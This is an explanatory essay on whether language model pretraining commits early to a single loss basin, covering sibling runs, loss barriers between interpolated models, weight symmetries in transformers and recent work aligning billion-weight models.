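# Testing whether language model pretraining commits to a solution early

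## Training runs, checkpoints and the line between two models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of writing. Running the same pretraining recipe twice produces two models with different internals, though they usually predict text about equally well. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that within roughly the first fifth of training, chance stops determining where an image classifier's run ends up. Nobody has established whether the same holds for large language models. Testing this requires a way to compare two finished models.

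### What happens in a run

A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Open-1B, a small language model, has 1.61 billion of them. It is a convenient example because Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) released its data, code and intermediate states along with the model.

For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Open-1B's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. Over its training run, Open-1B's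 loss fell from 6.59 to 2.58 on held-out text, a fixed set kept for measurement. The perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At 2.58 nats it is about 13, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13 tokens.

The losses of two models can be compared fairly only if they are measured on the same text. Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, Open-1B's loss on its training data rose from 2.56 to 2.66, while its held-out loss fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The model was improving, and Donaghy and colleagues attributed the rise in training loss to the changing mix of documents.

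In one training step, the software computes the model's loss on a batch of text sequences. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An optimizer combines this gradient with running averages of earlier ones and slightly adjusts every weight in a direction that should lower the loss. During most of Open-1B's run, a batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. The whole run took 80,957 steps.

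The learning rate scales each update to the model's weights. Open-1B's rate climbed for the first 667 steps (the warmup) to a peak of 0.00045, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that. So a difference between two copies of a model has more steps in which to grow if it arises early in the run, and the early steps after warmup are larger than later ones.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step. Donaghy and colleagues kept one every 100 steps. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They saved checkpoints at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps until step 143,000. Picking up a run where it left off requires the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data as well as the weights. Open-1B's developers saved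 these too, and when engineering trouble forced them to restart from checkpoints, they could check that the repeated steps matched.

### Where the randomness comes from

A random seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and the same generator with the same seed produces the same draws. Open-1B used a single seed, 42, for everything. Many projects use a different seed for each purpose, so an experimenter can change one source of randomness while keeping the others fixed.

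The initialization is the set of random weights a model starts with. Data order is the order in which the model sees the training text, and it also determines which texts share a batch. For the PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition". Their software shuffles documents before cutting the combined text into sequences, so a new seed changes the order and also produces sequences that appear in no other run.

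Hardware nondeterminism is a less obvious source of variation between runs, and no seed controls it. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding 0.4 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts that it computes in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can vary. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) could only switch this nondeterminism on or off in the software library they tested, and switching it off reduced speed by about 15%.

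Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a small image classifier for each source of randomness and measured how much the final accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points when only the initialization varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only rounding in the hardware's arithmetic varied. Changing one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produced about as much variation. They suggest that training amplifies small differences, so the size of the first difference hardly matters.

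That result may not be general. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed and found a spread of 0.047 in a standard image-quality score, which is smaller than the measurement's own sampling noise. The spread was 0.438 when every source of randomness varied. Neither experiment involved a large language model, so how much rounding alone would change one is mostly a guess.

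*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of language models with 300 million weights, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 nats when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so differences this small probably mean nothing. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares small Pythia-style models that differ only in initialization or only in data order. It suggests that data order may matter somewhat more for how different kinds of text contribute to learning.

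Initialization and data order may also interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the initializations and data orders of ten pretraining seeds into ninety new runs, then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower task) and scored how well it generalized. A seed's original score barely correlated with the scores of its initialization under other data orders (−0.12) or with those of its data order under other initializations (0.02). Each combination had only one run, so noise could explain part of this, but the result is evidence against the idea that some initializations are simply lucky.

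Training noise is all the randomness in a run after initialization. In language model pretraining it comes mainly from data order, but also from hardware. Donaghy and colleagues removed the hardware part by forcing every sum into a fixed order, so that any step of their run gives identical bits on different machines. It should therefore be possible, though inconvenient, to compare two runs that differ only in data order.

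### The straight line and the loss barrier

Suppose two models have the same architecture and weights W1 and W2. Every blend of them is also a model:

W(a) = aW1 + (1 − a)W2, with a between 0 and 1.

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.3 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, it is 0.2 at the midpoint, a = 0.5. Increasing a from 0 to 1 traces a straight line through weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Each point on the line is a single model, so measuring its loss doesn't require running both original models, as averaging their predictions would.

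The loss barrier is the highest loss along the line between two models minus the average loss of those two models. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *BUMP* for two models of about equal loss, and note that the peak is usually near the midpoint. In practice, researchers estimate the barrier by measuring the loss at points along the line. Kiss and colleagues used 25 points, and Frankle and colleagues used 30.

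Suppose two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.1 nats, and the loss peaks at 2.9 nats on the line between them. The average loss of the endpoints is 2.05, so the barrier is 2.9 − 2.05 = 0.85 nats. Since perplexity is e raised to the loss, a rise of 0.85 nats multiplies it by e^0.85, or about 2.3, from roughly 7.8 at the average endpoint loss to 18.2 at the peak. A model at the peak still predicts text far better than chance, but much worse than either endpoint.

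For comparison, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured barriers between independently trained models from Pythia, a public family of language models. The barriers ranged from 9.89 nats for the 14-million-weight model to 4.60 nats for the billion-weight model. Even a barrier of 4.60 nats multiplies perplexity by about 100.

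The formula can give a positive barrier just because the endpoint losses differ. In the worked example, if the loss never rose above 2.1 on the line, the barrier would still be 2.1 − 2.05 = 0.05. With endpoints at 2.0 and 3.0, it would be at least 0.5. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the loss at each point with an average of the endpoint losses weighted by a and 1 − a. When the endpoint losses are close, the two versions nearly agree.

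Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. The cut-off is a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues used classification error rather than loss and accepted a rise of under 2 percentage points, to allow for noise. That cut-off has no direct equivalent for loss measured in nats, so researchers working with language models have to choose and justify their own.

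A basin is a low-loss region of weight space in which every pair of models is linearly connected. A high barrier between two models shows that they lie in different basins. Inferring a shared basin from a low barrier requires an assumption, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss along the line between two models does not determine the loss on either side of it. Model A may be linearly connected to B, and B to C, while the line from A to C crosses a region of high loss. An experimenter with three models should therefore test all three pairs before concluding that they share a basin.

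### Why a curved path is not enough

Earlier work on image classifiers, summarized by Frankle and colleagues, found that a curve of nearly constant loss can join independently trained networks even when the loss rises much higher along the straight line between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports such paths for a small image generator and for a model that matches images with captions. The method repeatedly moves some of one model's weights part of the way toward the other's, then retrains briefly to bring the loss back down.

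A curved path of low loss can join two solutions even when the loss is higher on the straight line between them. For example, a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss (x² + y² − 1)² has zero loss at every point on the circle of radius 1. The circle joins the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

Barriers between real networks can also be high because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Suppose two networks are identical except that two hidden units, one that responds to dates and one that responds to names, have swapped places. Both networks produce the same outputs, but at the midpoint of the line between them, each of the two units responds half to dates and half to names, so the blended network can no longer tell dates from names.

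Transformers allow further changes that leave a model's function intact, such as rotating the internal coordinates that all the layers share. Li and Shen searched for changes of this kind that line the two models up, and the barrier for the billion-weight Pythia models fell from 4.60 to 0.23 nats. Because their search directly minimized the loss along the line between the models, 0.23 nats is the barrier after deliberate alignment, rather than the barrier between the models as training left them.

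If curved low-loss paths can join almost any two good solutions, finding one tells us little about whether two runs settled on the same solution. A straight path is a stricter test. Yao and colleagues note that the loss along the straight line between two models usually stays low only if the models have been aligned or share the early part of their training.

### Sibling runs and the question

To give two models the same early training, an experimenter can train one model to step k, save a checkpoint, and continue two copies of it to the end under different training noise. The experimenter then measures the loss barrier between the two final models. The copies are sibling runs, and k is their spawn point. Independent runs differ from the start, in initialization and usually in data order. Siblings begin with their units in the same order, so any barrier between them arose after the spawn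 point.

Two models spawned at the last step would be identical, with zero barrier between them, so every run trivially commits by the end. The useful question is whether a language model's pretraining commits well before then, and if so, at what step. Siblings spawned after that step would finish in the same basin whatever the training noise. The barrier measures average loss, and Kwok and colleagues observe that networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reports that models with matched pretraining loss still generalized differently after fine-tuning. A run could therefore settle on one basin early while much of what its users would notice is still undecided.

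## Early commitment in image classifiers

The evidence that a training run can settle early comes from image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues ran the sibling test, which they called instability analysis, on five of them. The smallest, LeNet, classifies handwritten digits. Two were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and two on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

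### When the networks became stable

The test measures classification error, the share of images that a network puts in the wrong category, instead of loss. The instability at step k is how far the error on the straight line between two siblings spawned at that step rises above the siblings' average error. In image classification, training noise includes the order of the images and augmentation (random alterations to each picture, such as flipping or shifting it).

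Frankle and colleagues counted a rise of under 2 percentage points as stable. They averaged over three initializations with three data orders each, and repeated the procedure for many values of k.

At k = 0, siblings share only their random initial weights. LeNet was already stable at this point, with a rise in error of less than one point. For the other four networks, the error between siblings rose to the level of random guessing, so a shared initialization was not enough for stability. Their instability fell as k grew, and all four became stable well before the end of training.

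| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of run | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The stability points in the table were measured on test images. When measured on training images, they did not change for the two CIFAR-10 networks, but ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any spawn point that Frankle and colleagues tried. So for the larger networks, how early stability appears depends somewhat on whether it is measured on training or test images.

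The networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. ResNet-50 was misclassifying more than half of the test images, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. Siblings also moved far apart after that point. Two ResNet-20 siblings spawned at step 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as a network travels in its entire run. The blends between them still classified images about as well as they did, so a shared basin can evidently be very wide.

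A pair of siblings spawned late has less time to separate, so the falling instability might only reflect shorter training. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every pair for the full number of steps, whatever the spawn point, and restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. For example, a ResNet-20 pair spawned at step 2,000 of a 63,000-step run trained for another 63,000 steps. The instability was indistinguishable from that in the original experiment. They ran this control only on the CIFAR-10 networks, but shorter training is a weaker explanation for the ImageNet networks, which became stable with about four fifths of their training left.

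### The first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the sibling test while tracking what else changed inside the network. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The barrier between siblings fell close to zero once the spawn point was two to five epochs into the run. Standard training schedules cut the learning rate in later epochs, which alone could make a network settle. To test for this, they also trained at a constant rate for 200 epochs, and the barrier still vanished within two or three epochs, or 1 to 1.5% of the run. They found the same pattern in a wider network and a simpler one.

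They also measured the neural tangent kernel. For any two images, the kernel describes how much a small weight update that changes the network's output on one would also change its output on the other. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, the network would behave like a model whose outputs are a linear function of its weights. The cross-entropy loss of such a model is convex, so the loss on a straight line between two solutions never rises above a weighted average of the losses at the ends. Siblings therefore could not end up in separate basins.

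In the real networks, the kernel changed rapidly during the same few epochs when the barrier disappeared, then slowly and steadily afterwards. Fort and colleagues then trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained only the approximation. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from switching at initialization. After 30 to 90 epochs, the approximation did about as well as normal training.

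This suggests that a network may commit because, after a short chaotic period, it behaves enough like a linear model that only one basin remains within reach. The evidence is mostly that several quantities settle at the same time, which could happen for other reasons. The linear approximation also needed 15 to 45% of the run to match normal training, long after the barrier had disappeared. It matched networks trained at a very low learning rate sooner, at about the time the barrier disappeared, so it describes training at low learning rates better than at ordinary ones.

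Siblings in the same basin still disagree on some images. Fort and colleagues measured this disagreement on a scale where 1 means that the two networks make unrelated errors. It fell as the spawn point moved later, and it kept falling after the barrier had reached zero. Frankle and colleagues had also counted disagreements, but in their unpruned networks the number stayed roughly the same at every spawn point, even after the networks became stable. Both teams used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and it is unclear why their results differ.

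### Changing a single weight

In the experiments so far, siblings receive different noise at every step after the spawn point. A barrier between them shows that noise pushed them apart at some stage, but not when, or how much noise it took. Kwok and colleagues redesigned the test so that the two copies differ by one controlled change:

1. Train a network to step t and copy it.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy.
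3. Train both copies to the end on identical batches, with identical augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks.

They confirmed that the two copies finish identical without the change in the second step. They scaled each change relative to the network's initial weights, so a change of magnitude 0.01 is about 1% of the size of those weights. Some changes followed the gradient of one extra batch, which imitates a single step of training noise, and others were in a random direction.

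Kwok and colleagues ran most of their experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights against the gradient of each batch. The standard run lasted 25,000 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 2%. At initialization, a change of 0.01% along a batch gradient led to a large barrier at the end of training. They then restricted the change to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight was still enough. That change is well below the size of the rounding differences that hardware introduces. This result extends Summers and Dinneen's finding about tiny weight changes from the spread in accuracy to basins.

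The sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through the run, around step 125, while the learning rate was still warming up. Sensitivity kept falling after that, and past the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

A run therefore seems to commit gradually. It withstands larger disturbances as training goes on, and the step at which siblings start to share a basin depends on the size of ordinary training noise. As expected, a single change produced smaller barriers than different noise at every step did, so a network that withstands one disturbed step may still diverge under many.

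To test whether the copies had learned the same function with their units in a different order, Kwok and colleagues tried to match the units of one copy to those of the other. This method partly lowers barriers between independent runs, but it did not lower the barriers between these copies at all. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better matching method would succeed.

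Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of the run made training more stable. So did using a network with 8 layers instead of 20 and twice the width, which was the most stable of the settings compared. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients, made training less stable. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up worked better than either alone, but changes at initialization still led to barriers.

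The effect of batch size is disputed, even within the paper. According to the main text, raising the batch from 128 to 512 images improved stability, but according to an appendix, it raised the barriers. The two passages also conflict on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) trained pairs of networks from a shared initialization under different noise, and Kwok and colleagues summarize it as finding that larger batches, lower learning rates and warm-up all help. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) also reports that larger batches help, but it relies on the 2023 paper for this and so adds no independent evidence.

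The newer experiment's design may explain some of the confusion. A larger batch averages over more images, so the gradients of two siblings differ less at each step. This advantage can't appear in that experiment, because it sets the size of the difference between the copies by hand and then trains both on the same batches. The 2023 result is probably the better guide for siblings under ordinary training noise.

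### Curvature between siblings

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) argues that noise can keep two siblings apart even where the loss between them is flat. A low loss barrier therefore does not guarantee that training could move a network from one sibling to the other.

They illustrate this with a model that has two weights, x and y, and a loss of ½g(y)x², where g(y) is always positive. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, which forms a valley with a level floor along y. The valley's walls are steeper where g(y) is larger. Training noise keeps moving x away from zero, and the average of x² is T/g(y), where T is an effective temperature roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Whenever x is not zero, the loss also slopes along y, towards places where the walls are less steep. On average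 this gives a push proportional to −T·g′(y)/g(y), so the network drifts towards flatter regions even though the floor is level. Without noise, the push disappears. Di Carlo and colleagues call a stretch of high curvature between two solutions an entropic barrier.

They first looked for this on curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed nearly constant along the paths, but its curvature rose sharply in the middle. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them, moving each one back onto the path after every few steps. The networks drifted to the nearby end, in one case even though the loss rose along the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Adam and SGD with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, caused stronger drift than plain SGD.

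The sibling experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. As the spawn point moved later, the loss barrier between siblings fell quickly, but the hump in curvature on the straight line between them persisted to later spawn points. Siblings that pass the loss test may therefore still be in separate regions, with training noise rarely moving a run from one to the other. If so, a run keeps settling after the loss test indicates that it has committed.

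It is hard to say how much later. Di Carlo and colleagues compared the two kinds of barrier by dividing the highest value on the line by the lowest, for both loss and curvature. Loss and curvature are different quantities, so the comparison is rough. The researchers also observed the drift only on the paths between independent networks. It is reasonable to infer that noise confines siblings in the same way, but they did not test this directly.

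### The argument for language models

*Model Merging* (2026), an account of methods for combining trained networks, still presents early commitment as a finding about standard vision models. The argument by analogy for language models is roughly that image classifiers commit early because of how large networks train, not because of anything special about images, and that language model pretraining is similar enough to classifier training for the same thing to happen.

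The evidence that classifiers commit early is strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on harder tasks. LeNet was stable from the start on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 networks became stable after 1.5 to 3% of the training run, and the ImageNet networks took 16 to 20%, or longer when stability was measured on training images. If harder tasks delay commitment, language modelling could delay it further. The five networks also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the trend can't be extrapolated precisely, but it is a reason for caution about applying the 3% figure to language models.

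It is harder to judge whether the cause is general. Fort and colleagues saw the same transition in several architectures, and Kwok and colleagues found that every setting they tried was unstable near initialization. But the experiments that followed training from random weights all used image classifiers, nearly all of them convolutional. Kwok and colleagues tested transformers, the architecture behind language models, only in fine-tuning, where more pretraining sometimes made the models less stable.

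The remaining step is the claim that pretraining has no feature that would postpone commitment. Some features could delay commitment and others could hasten it, but nobody has measured how large these effects are in a language model, so we can't add them up to find the net effect.

Width suggests earlier commitment. Open-1B has nearly 6,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20, and the wide, shallow network was the most stable in Kwok and colleagues' comparison. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* shows theoretically that, in networks with a single hidden layer, the barrier between two solutions whose units have been matched eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or faster, where m is the number of hidden units. At the 1/√m rate, quadrupling m halves the barrier. However, this result applies to matched solutions rather than siblings, and the wide network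 in Kwok and colleagues' comparison was also shallower, while large language models are both wide and deep.

The number of weights alone does not determine when a network becomes stable. Frankle and colleagues removed about five sixths of ResNet-20's weights, keeping those that were largest after training, and the remaining network was stable from step 500, earlier than the full one. When they removed weights at random instead, the network never became stable. They chose which weights to keep using networks that had already been trained, so the pruned network had a kind of advance information.

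*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides weak evidence that larger language models are less sensitive to data order. It trained Pythia models of several sizes on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. In the smaller models, random order made gradients vary more from batch to batch, and the gap between orders narrowed as the models grew. The evidence is weak because the experiment did not measure barriers, and sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source.

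**Large batches** probably also favor earlier commitment. Open-1B's batch of 1,152 sequences is nine times the size of ResNet-20's batch of 128 images, and each sequence contains thousands of predictions. Siblings should therefore receive more similar gradients, though predictions within one document aren't independent. According to Di Carlo and colleagues, larger batches also weaken entropic barriers, which would make the loss barrier a more complete test.

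Language model pretraining does not normally augment the text at random, which removes one source of noise. The classifier experiments did not separate the effect of augmentation from that of data order, so we can't tell how much this matters.

Developers usually pretrain language models with Adam or a close variant, which suggests later commitment. Kwok and colleagues found Adam less stable than SGD, and it responded more strongly to curvature in Di Carlo and colleagues' experiments. LeNet was stable from the start with Adam, but its task was much easier. Both comparisons used small image networks, and at least Kwok and colleagues ran the optimizers at different learning rates (0.003 for Adam and 0.1 for SGD).

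**A single pass over the data** is the difference with the least certain effect. ResNet-20 had seen each CIFAR-10 image about five times by step 2,000, and ResNet-50 needed 18 passes through ImageNet, but a language model usually sees most of its text once. If a network has to revisit examples before it settles, pretraining might never reach commitment in any useful sense. Kwok and colleagues' results count against this, because stability rose steeply within about 125 steps, or 16,000 images, which is less than a third of one pass. But that was stability against a single small change, and stability against continuing noise took several passes.

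It is just as unclear whether Open-1B's warm-up is long or short. Its 667 steps are more than the 500 in Kwok and colleagues' standard run, but they make up 0.8% of training, compared with 2% in that run. The answer depends on whether the number of steps or the share of the run matters, and so does the estimate of when Open-1B commits. If ResNet-20's 2,000 steps carried over directly, Open-1B would commit at step 2,000, or 2.5% of the way through its run. If ResNet-50's 20% carried over, it would commit at around step 16,000.

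## What commitment could mean for a language model

Estimating when Open-1B commits requires a definition of commitment, and at least four are plausible. A run could satisfy some without satisfying the others.

Basin commitment is the direct analogue of the image-classifier result for language models. A run has committed to a basin by step k if siblings spawned at k finish training with a loss barrier close to zero between them, regardless of their training noise. Showing this requires several siblings with a low barrier between every pair, measured on their unmodified final weights.

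Two independently trained models may look unrelated only because their weights are in different but equivalent settings, like the two networks with swapped hidden units. They have aligned connectivity if switching one of them to another equivalent setting brings the barrier between them close to zero. If every pair of runs from a recipe had aligned connectivity, chance would determine only which equivalent setting a run ended in, so the run would in effect be committed from the start.

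Behavioral commitment holds at step k if sibling runs branched at that step give nearly the same outputs on the same inputs, however much their weights differ. Similar average scores are not enough to show this, because two models can reach the same average while making different mistakes.

Data commitment is the most demanding definition. It holds at step k if a later change in the kind of training text no longer affects where the model ends up. Training noise only reshuffles text from a single mixture, whereas here the mixture itself can change. To test for data commitment, an experimenter would copy a checkpoint, train one copy on different text for a while, and then train both on the same text. The two should finish no further apart than copies that differ only in training noise. Enough training on different text would presumably change any model, so a claim of data commitment has to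 specify how large a change it covers.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a related experiment on OLMo-2-1B, an openly released model. The experiment copied a checkpoint taken after about 49 billion tokens and trained each copy on a different final window of 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training history. Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers). The experiment measured how much preference training reduced each copy's tendency to refuse requests, so that copies that started with a stronger tendency would not be mistaken for copies that lost less of it. The final window still affected what post-training did. That counts against data commitment at that point in the run, but the copies never returned to shared pretraining text, so the experiment did not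 test whether the window's effect would fade.

### Different weights, same function

A transformer carries information about each token through its layers as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately using hidden units, or neurons. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Li and Shen describe the main symmetries.

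The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder its neurons, as described earlier. A feed-forward network computes φ(xU + b)V, where x is the input, U and b are the incoming weights, V is the outgoing weights, and φ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the columns of U, the entries of b and the rows of V in the same way leaves the output unchanged, because the output is a sum over neurons. Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons per layer, so each layer has 8,192! equivalent orderings. The attention heads in a layer can also swap places, since the layer adds up their outputs.

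Rotating the residual stream can also leave the model's function unchanged, though this is less obvious. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the list of numbers to a standard size. Rotating a list doesn't change its size. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5. So the function stays the same if every component that writes to the stream applies the same rotation and every component that reads from it applies the reverse. Some models also subtract the mean during normalization. Li and Shen show that moving part of this step into the neighboring weights lets rotations preserve the function exactly in those models too.

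Each attention head has further symmetries. A head computes how much one token attends to another by multiplying a query by a key, so only the product of the query and key weights matters. A matching change to the key weights can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the query weights, and the same is true of the weights that read and write the head's values. Some methods of encoding token position restrict which matrices leave the head's behavior unchanged. Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers, 6 and 2 in one model and 2 and 6 in another. Both products are 12, but at the midpoint between the models both weights are 4 and the product is 16. Interpolating between two heads with identical behavior can therefore produce a barrier.

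Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, have additional symmetries. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under mild conditions, the gating mechanism, which scores the experts, has exactly two symmetries. The experts can be reordered, and the same amount can be added to every expert's score, because only differences between scores affect the result. An experimenter who ignores these symmetries could mistake an equivalent copy for a different solution.

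### Why siblings share coordinates

At initialization, no neuron has a special role, and every ordering of the random weights is equally likely. Which neuron ends up responding to dates is a matter of chance, so there is no reason to expect two independent runs to agree on it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this. When independently trained models were matched by comparing their weights, the angles of the best rotation were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the models' internal coordinates appeared to be unrelated.

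Siblings' neurons, heads and axes correspond exactly at the spawn point. Training could make them drift apart, but two results suggest that the correspondence usually survives. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained two independent image classifiers and found one reordering of neurons that aligned the trained networks. They then spawned child runs from each parent at various points in training. The parents' reordering also aligned children of different parents when the children were spawned from about epoch 5 onward, which is also when children of the same parent became linearly connected.

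*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) provides evidence from language models, but it studied post-training rather than siblings. It compared related models in the coordinates they had inherited, using a measure of how their layers interact. Fitting a rotation on half of the prompts barely changed the effect on the other half, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). A few hundred billion tokens of separate pretraining could disturb the coordinates more than post-training does.

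Basin commitment uses raw weights so that a low barrier between siblings can't be a product of the search for an alignment. A high raw barrier is more ambiguous, since the siblings may have learned different functions or may only have drifted into different coordinates. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, reordering neurons did not help, but transformers have many more symmetries to try.

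### Aligning models with a billion weights

Li and Shen's study from June 2026 is the hardest test of aligned connectivity so far. Earlier attempts used much smaller models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* lowered barriers between separately trained text models by reordering their units. Theus and colleagues added rotations and reduced the barrier from 4.35 nats to 0.41 in a six-layer GPT-2-style model.

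Li and Shen used pairs of publicly released models. One model in each Pythia pair trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and the other trained on a version of it with duplicates removed. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Rewrite the normalization in both models so that rotations of the residual stream are exact symmetries.
2. Match neurons and heads by comparing weights, without using any text, and keep these orderings fixed.
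3. Choose a random point on the line between the two models, measure the blended model's loss on a batch of Wikipedia text, and adjust the rotations, scalings and head transformations of both models to reduce it.
4. Repeat for up to 50,000 steps, then measure the loss along the line on held-out Wikipedia text.

Each original model computes the same function throughout, and only the models between them change. Li and Shen prove that transforming both endpoints gives no more freedom than transforming one, but it makes the search easier. The barrier for Pythia-1B was 0.42 nats with Theus and colleagues' one-sided method and 0.23 nats with the two-sided method.

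| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two models | Perplexity one tenth of the way | Highest perplexity measured on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| HF 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 11.7 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 |

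The two HF models have the same architecture, but one was trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile. The perplexities in the table come from the aligned models.

The Pythia results suggest that size does not prevent alignment, since the barrier at 6.9 billion weights is slightly lower than at one billion. OLMo-7B is about the same size as the largest Pythia pair, but its barrier is more than eight times as high. Li and Shen suggest that data, initialization or optimization could explain the gap. The search may also have failed to find a good alignment. Sharma and colleagues point out that such a failure is not evidence that none exists, so the measured barrier of 1.53 nats is an upper limit on the lowest achievable one.

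### Does the search reveal a connection or create one?

The main objection to these results is that a search for low loss along the line could have tuned the blended models to do well on Wikipedia text without the two original models having much in common. The search had plenty of freedom to do this, with about 19 million adjustable numbers. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, and each head has two transformations of up to 256 × 256 numbers, which makes about 17 million. The rotation of the residual stream adds 2 million.

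The perplexities one tenth of the way along the line support the objection. After alignment, a blend that is 90% one Pythia-1B model has a perplexity of 13.0 on Wikipedia text, 27% lower than that model's own. Before alignment, the same blend had a perplexity of 23.8, worse than either model's. The simplest explanation is that the search adapted the blends to Wikipedia. Because of the dip in perplexity, the reported barrier of 0.23 nats also understates the hump. The loss rises by 0.54 nats from its lowest measured point on the line to its highest.

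The dip could also come from blending aligned networks, without any tuning. Kiss and colleagues found that blends of aligned image classifiers improve slightly near the ends of the line, even though their method aligned the networks by comparing weights, without optimizing the loss. But the gain was at most about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in fully trained networks, and it's not clear that the same effect could lower perplexity by a quarter. I expect tuning to explain most of the dip. Measuring the aligned Pythia blends on code or legal text would help separate the two explanations.

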